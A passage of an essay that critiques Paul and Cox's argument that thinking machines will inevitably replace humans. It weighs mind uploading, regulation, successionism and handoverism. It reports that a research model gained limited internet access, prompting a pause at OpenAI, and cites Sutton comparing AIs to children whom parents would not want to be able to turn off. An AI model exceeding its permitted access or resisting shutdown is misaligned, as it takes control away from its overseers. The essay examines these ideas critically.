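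The other forecasters misjudged the route too. Moravec favored robotics partly because examining working brains is so tedious. Researchers instead let simple artificial neurons learn from data, without first working out how real brains do it. Vinge thought that improving human intelligence through networks and better interfaces would very likely be easier than building intelligence from scratch. Rubin came closest when he wrote in 2003 that the milestones would in all likelihood not arrive in the way the enthusiasts claimed, although he also thought that ruling out ever reaching any of them was a matter of faith.

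Paul and Cox reasoned that people could replicate the processes of thought because those processes are knowable. Engineers understand neither the brain nor, in much detail, the machines they have built, yet those machines do much of what thinking does. This success supports the conclusion that machines can rival human thought, but it does little to show that anyone will soon understand a particular person's brain well enough to copy it.

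The timing is also a problem. Uploading can save people from obsolescence only if it is available by the time machines surpass them. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is even roughly right, superintelligence could arrive decades before researchers, at their present pace, can map a human brain. The best defence of the original forecast is probably that superintelligent machines might then speed up the mapping enormously, but people would be relying on their competitors to make uploading possible.

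## Is replacement unstoppable, and should it be welcomed?

In 2015 Edge asked nearly 200 writers what they thought about machines that think. Paul begins his answer by assuming the main steps of the 1996 argument, from the claim that minds are physical to the claim that human brains will become obsolete. He then says artificial superminds are probably a good idea, because humans are "severely limited", they damage the planet while its diseases kill them, and species come and go anyway. He sees even less reason to give *Homo sapiens* special protection if its successors can think consciously.

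Paul adds that such opinions hardly matter. Nobody could build a flying machine in 1901, the year his grandmother was born, and now people build aeroplanes in their garages. Scientists worked out the structure of DNA shortly before he was born, and now schoolchildren do experiments with it. He expects thinking machines to follow the same path. Once ordinary computing equipment is good enough, lots of people will want to make cyberminds or become them, and governments will pass laws against it in vain. He therefore compares the discussion to the "pretty useless" nineteenth-century debates about powered flight. In his view, if the technology never works, there is nothing to discuss, and if it does, the machines will take over regardless of what anyone said beforehand.

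Paul reassures readers that machines will not enslave them, because companies already try to use as little human labour as they can. He advises people to avoid obsolescence by uploading their minds, which he thinks could also let nature recover.

### Is it pointless to debate machine minds?

Paul's dilemma resembles an ancient puzzle called the lazy argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated to die, a doctor can't help, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero reports that the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. Similarly, even if thinking machines are certain to arrive, what people say and do now may affect how that happens.

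Paul doesn't consider that the technology might work but people might still decide when it arrives and what the machines value. The roboticist Joshua Bongard described a similar possibility in his own answer to Edge, which appears in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. He imagined telling one machine to remove broken parts from a conveyor belt, another to educate a displaced worker, and a third to survive, reproduce and improve. Bongard expected researchers to learn how to build all three, and thought the last kind would leave humans very little time. But he wrote that the choice of which to create "is up to us all".

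The history of flight gives Paul less support than he thinks. Governments decide who may fly an aeroplane and where, even if somebody was always going to build one. In the United States, most home-built aeroplanes need an airworthiness certificate, and a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted more than fifty years. The most advanced AI is also more like a large airliner, which only a few companies can build, than a small plane that someone can build in a garage. In an interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun points out that so few people have the skill to build such AI that their personal beliefs could shape decisions for all of civilisation.

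Human cloning is a clearer counterexample. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, the year *Beyond Humanity* appeared. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, but by the end of 2025 there was no credible report of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning. Paul could fairly reply that hardly anyone needs a clone, whereas companies, armies and hospitals can all use better machines.

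### Can governments and companies stop it?

Competition is a better argument for inevitability than the history of flight. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, also writing for Edge, predicted that generally intelligent machines would be fairly cheap to introduce once they were feasible, so every large company and government would have to use them or risk extinction. Most people might prefer a world without such machines, but none of these organizations could safely hold back alone. Rivals can sometimes solve this problem by agreeing to hold back together. They have not done so yet, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that calls for a coordinated slowdown divided the AI industry in September 2026.

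Governments and companies can interrupt development, and both did so in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). But Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, and neither interruption lasted three weeks. If Paul meant that laws would have no effect, he was wrong, but nobody has yet tested whether a law could stop the technology permanently.

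OpenAI paused because a research model had gained limited internet access, which is less encouraging. In 2015 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Edge that people could prevent a runaway intelligence explosion by limiting the resources that machines give to the new machines they design. He thought this would be easy in practice, since engineers do it whenever they test a new device, but it now looks harder.

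Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also help Paul's case. The best of them are only months behind the leading models. A government can order a company to stop offering a model online, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. It has more power over the training of the next leading model, because that takes a huge amount of computing equipment, which is difficult to hide.

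A law can matter even if it only causes delay. Suppose a hundred groups are trying to build a supermind and each has a 2% chance of succeeding in any year, independently of the others. The average wait is a little over a year. If laws reduce the number of groups to five, the average wait rises to about ten years, but the chance that at least one group succeeds within a century is still above 99.9%. So even if Paul is right about the long run, he could be wrong that laws are futile, because ten years might be long enough to learn how to control the machines.

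Even Rubin, a critic of Paul and Cox, saw little promise in limiting the power of computers, because people find them so useful. He hoped instead to persuade people to value human life more highly. The historian Nathaniel Comfort is sceptical. In *Posthumans’ Inhumanity to Man*, his review of Rubin's later book for Issues in Science and Technology, he says that an appeal to modesty is no realistic alternative to the "technological juggernaut".

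The belief that nobody can stop the machines may also help make it true, since someone who is sure that a rival will soon build superintelligence has little reason to refuse to build it first. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he expects humanity to lose control to a superintelligence "which we cannot stop at this point", though he would prefer another outcome. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks this attitude is common in the industry, and that people share it because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they think it is good.

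The belief can also be comforting. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that the pain eases if replacement seems inevitable or even desirable. This might explain why people would believe on weak evidence that replacement is inevitable, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

### Would the world be better with machines in our place?

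Paul and Cox write in *Beyond Humanity*: "First we suffer, then we die. This is the great human dilemma." Rubin, who quotes the passage in The New Atlantis, calls writers who predict and welcome human replacement "extinctionists", a label they did not choose. He thinks that love and courage may be inseparable from human limits. A reader commenting on Messerly's (2016) *Summary of Charles T. Rubin’s, “Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature”* replied that it is easier to praise the human condition from a comfortable life in a rich country than when you are sick or poor.

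The reader has a point, but a sick person mainly wants to get better. A successor that never suffers or dies doesn't help the people who still suffer and die. Paul's complaint that humans are badly designed has the same weakness. He blames the design for the deaths of so many children, but medicine, sanitation and better food have cut the share who die before age five to below 4% without replacing anybody.

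Paul's concern for nature is also hard to reconcile with his view of evolution. He dismisses attempts to preserve humans because species come and go, yet he regrets the damage that humans do and hopes that nature will recover its former vitality. If turnover is how evolution works, the extinctions that humans cause are part of it. Paul might answer that he cares about the richness of life as a whole, not about any one species. But then he has to show that a world run by machines would be richer, and turnover alone can't show that. Paul uses arguments from both radical environmentalists and transhumanists. The critic Adam Kirsch, whose book was the subject of a Commonweal symposium, argues that both groups welcome the end of humanity's reign, although the environmentalists condemn technology and the transhumanists embrace it.

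Rubin objects that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges people to disappear, and that they may keep changing their surroundings to suit themselves for as long as they can. He adds that intelligence is only one human quality, so there is no reason to maximise it at the expense of the others. In his answer to Edge, the software artist Scott Draves used evolution to argue for coexistence. He wrote that when complex cells, multicellular organisms and brains appeared, the older systems remained and the new ones worked with them.

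Paul's claim that humans deserve no exceptional protection is harder to answer. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, takes a similar view. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children, saying parents wouldn't want to be able to turn their children off, and says there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". But people don't need exceptional protection to object to being replaced. Killing someone or taking their home is wrong because of what it does to that person, whether or not human DNA is sacred. If machines are conscious, they deserve consideration too, but that doesn't entitle them to everything people have.

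The claim that replacement should be welcomed is more persuasive if the change is voluntary and gradual. If people chose to have fewer children over many generations and left the world to conscious machines, perhaps nobody would be wronged, and the remaining question would be whether the machines' world was good.

Rubin doubts that people could tell whether the machines' world would be good, because what is good for machines need not be good by human standards. He compares us to a lemur trying to imagine a good human life. Human lives may contain much of value that a lemur can't understand, so the comparison doesn't show that the machines' world would be worse than ours. But the lemur would still have no reason to give up its own life for human ones.

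Moravec offers the best answer to this objection. He told The Futurist (1999) that intelligent machines "will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". If he is right, much of what people care about would outlive them. Today's AI systems do learn from human writing, but a machine can learn what people value without coming to value it. Whether it comes to share those values depends partly on how people train it. So Paul could not rely on Moravec's answer and still say that what people think now hardly matters.

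### Would an upload be the same person?

Paul hopes that people will join the machines' world by uploading themselves. Rubin replies that an upload may be somebody else. Moravec had defended his pattern theory of identity by arguing that a person's body changes greatly over a lifetime, yet the person remains. Rubin thinks these changes go deeper than Moravec allows, since people at 45 have different longings and duties than they had at 16, partly because their bodies have aged. An upload would change far more, because it would think much faster, never have to forget anything and sense the world differently. Rubin suggests that the upload would relate to the original person roughly as an adult relates to an old photograph of themselves as a baby, whom they recognise only because other people say who it is.

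A defender could use the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. Adults don't remember being babies, but hardly anyone thinks that babies die by growing up. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future is connected to you through memory, character and intentions, even if that person is not strictly you and doesn't have your brain. Suppose that a machine makes a perfect copy of a woman and she then dies. On Parfit's view, this is about as good for her as ordinary survival. If he is right, uploading could be worth having even though Rubin's doubts about identity are justified. But a person about to die in the scanner would need unusual confidence in the theory to find it consoling.

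Paul's own premises create a further problem for uploading. He wants people to move into "rapidly improving cyberbrains" to keep up with the machines. An upload would have to keep improving or it would soon be obsolete again, and after enough improvement it may have little in common with the person it came from. Moravec accepted this. In a passage Rubin quotes, he calls uploading a "temporary defense" against the worst aspects of death, because immortals would have to "die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors. Each would end up completely changed, with its old memories and interests archived at best. The change might be gradual enough for Parfit's connections to hold from year to year, as they do in an ordinary life, but after enough years the upload might not care about anything the original person cared about.

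### What would machines do with the people who remain?

Paul's reassurance covers only slavery. Machines with no use for human labour would have no reason to enslave people, but they could still harm or neglect them. Americans kept more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and only about 3 million in 1960, after engines had taken over most of their work. This decline happened without any hostility towards the animals. Human workers have more power than horses because they can refuse to work, but they would lose this power if nobody needed their labour.

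Rubin asks why machines would treat a defeated competitor as a parent rather than as prey. He is right that evolution gives no reason to expect kindness. But he also argues that nobody can predict the motives of such alien minds, and that would also rule out predicting that they will be predators.

Bach's account is more useful. He holds that intelligence doesn't come with motives, so artificial minds would at first pursue the aims of the organisations and people using them. Their view of humans would then depend on who builds them and why. Paul doesn't discuss this, although his title question is what AIs will think of human minds. Apart from his remark about slavery, he says almost nothing about AIs' attitude to humans.

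### Who defends machine successors now?

A few people openly defend replacement. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes AI successionists, who think it wrong to hold back machines that could become our moral superiors, even if humans go extinct. Sutton is sympathetic, and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium in 2025 on creating a "worthy successor", according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Others favour a handover, in which humanity survives but a benevolent AI directs its future. Teslo attributes this view to the blogger Scott Alexander, and Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees share it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea of people surrendering their free will and wants AI to remain subject to democratic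 processes, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, is unconvinced. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, also opposes a handover, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one better alternative to a handover, which is not building superintelligence at all. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many who reject successionism still want transformed or uploaded versions of themselves to replace the biological species, which is close to what Paul recommended.
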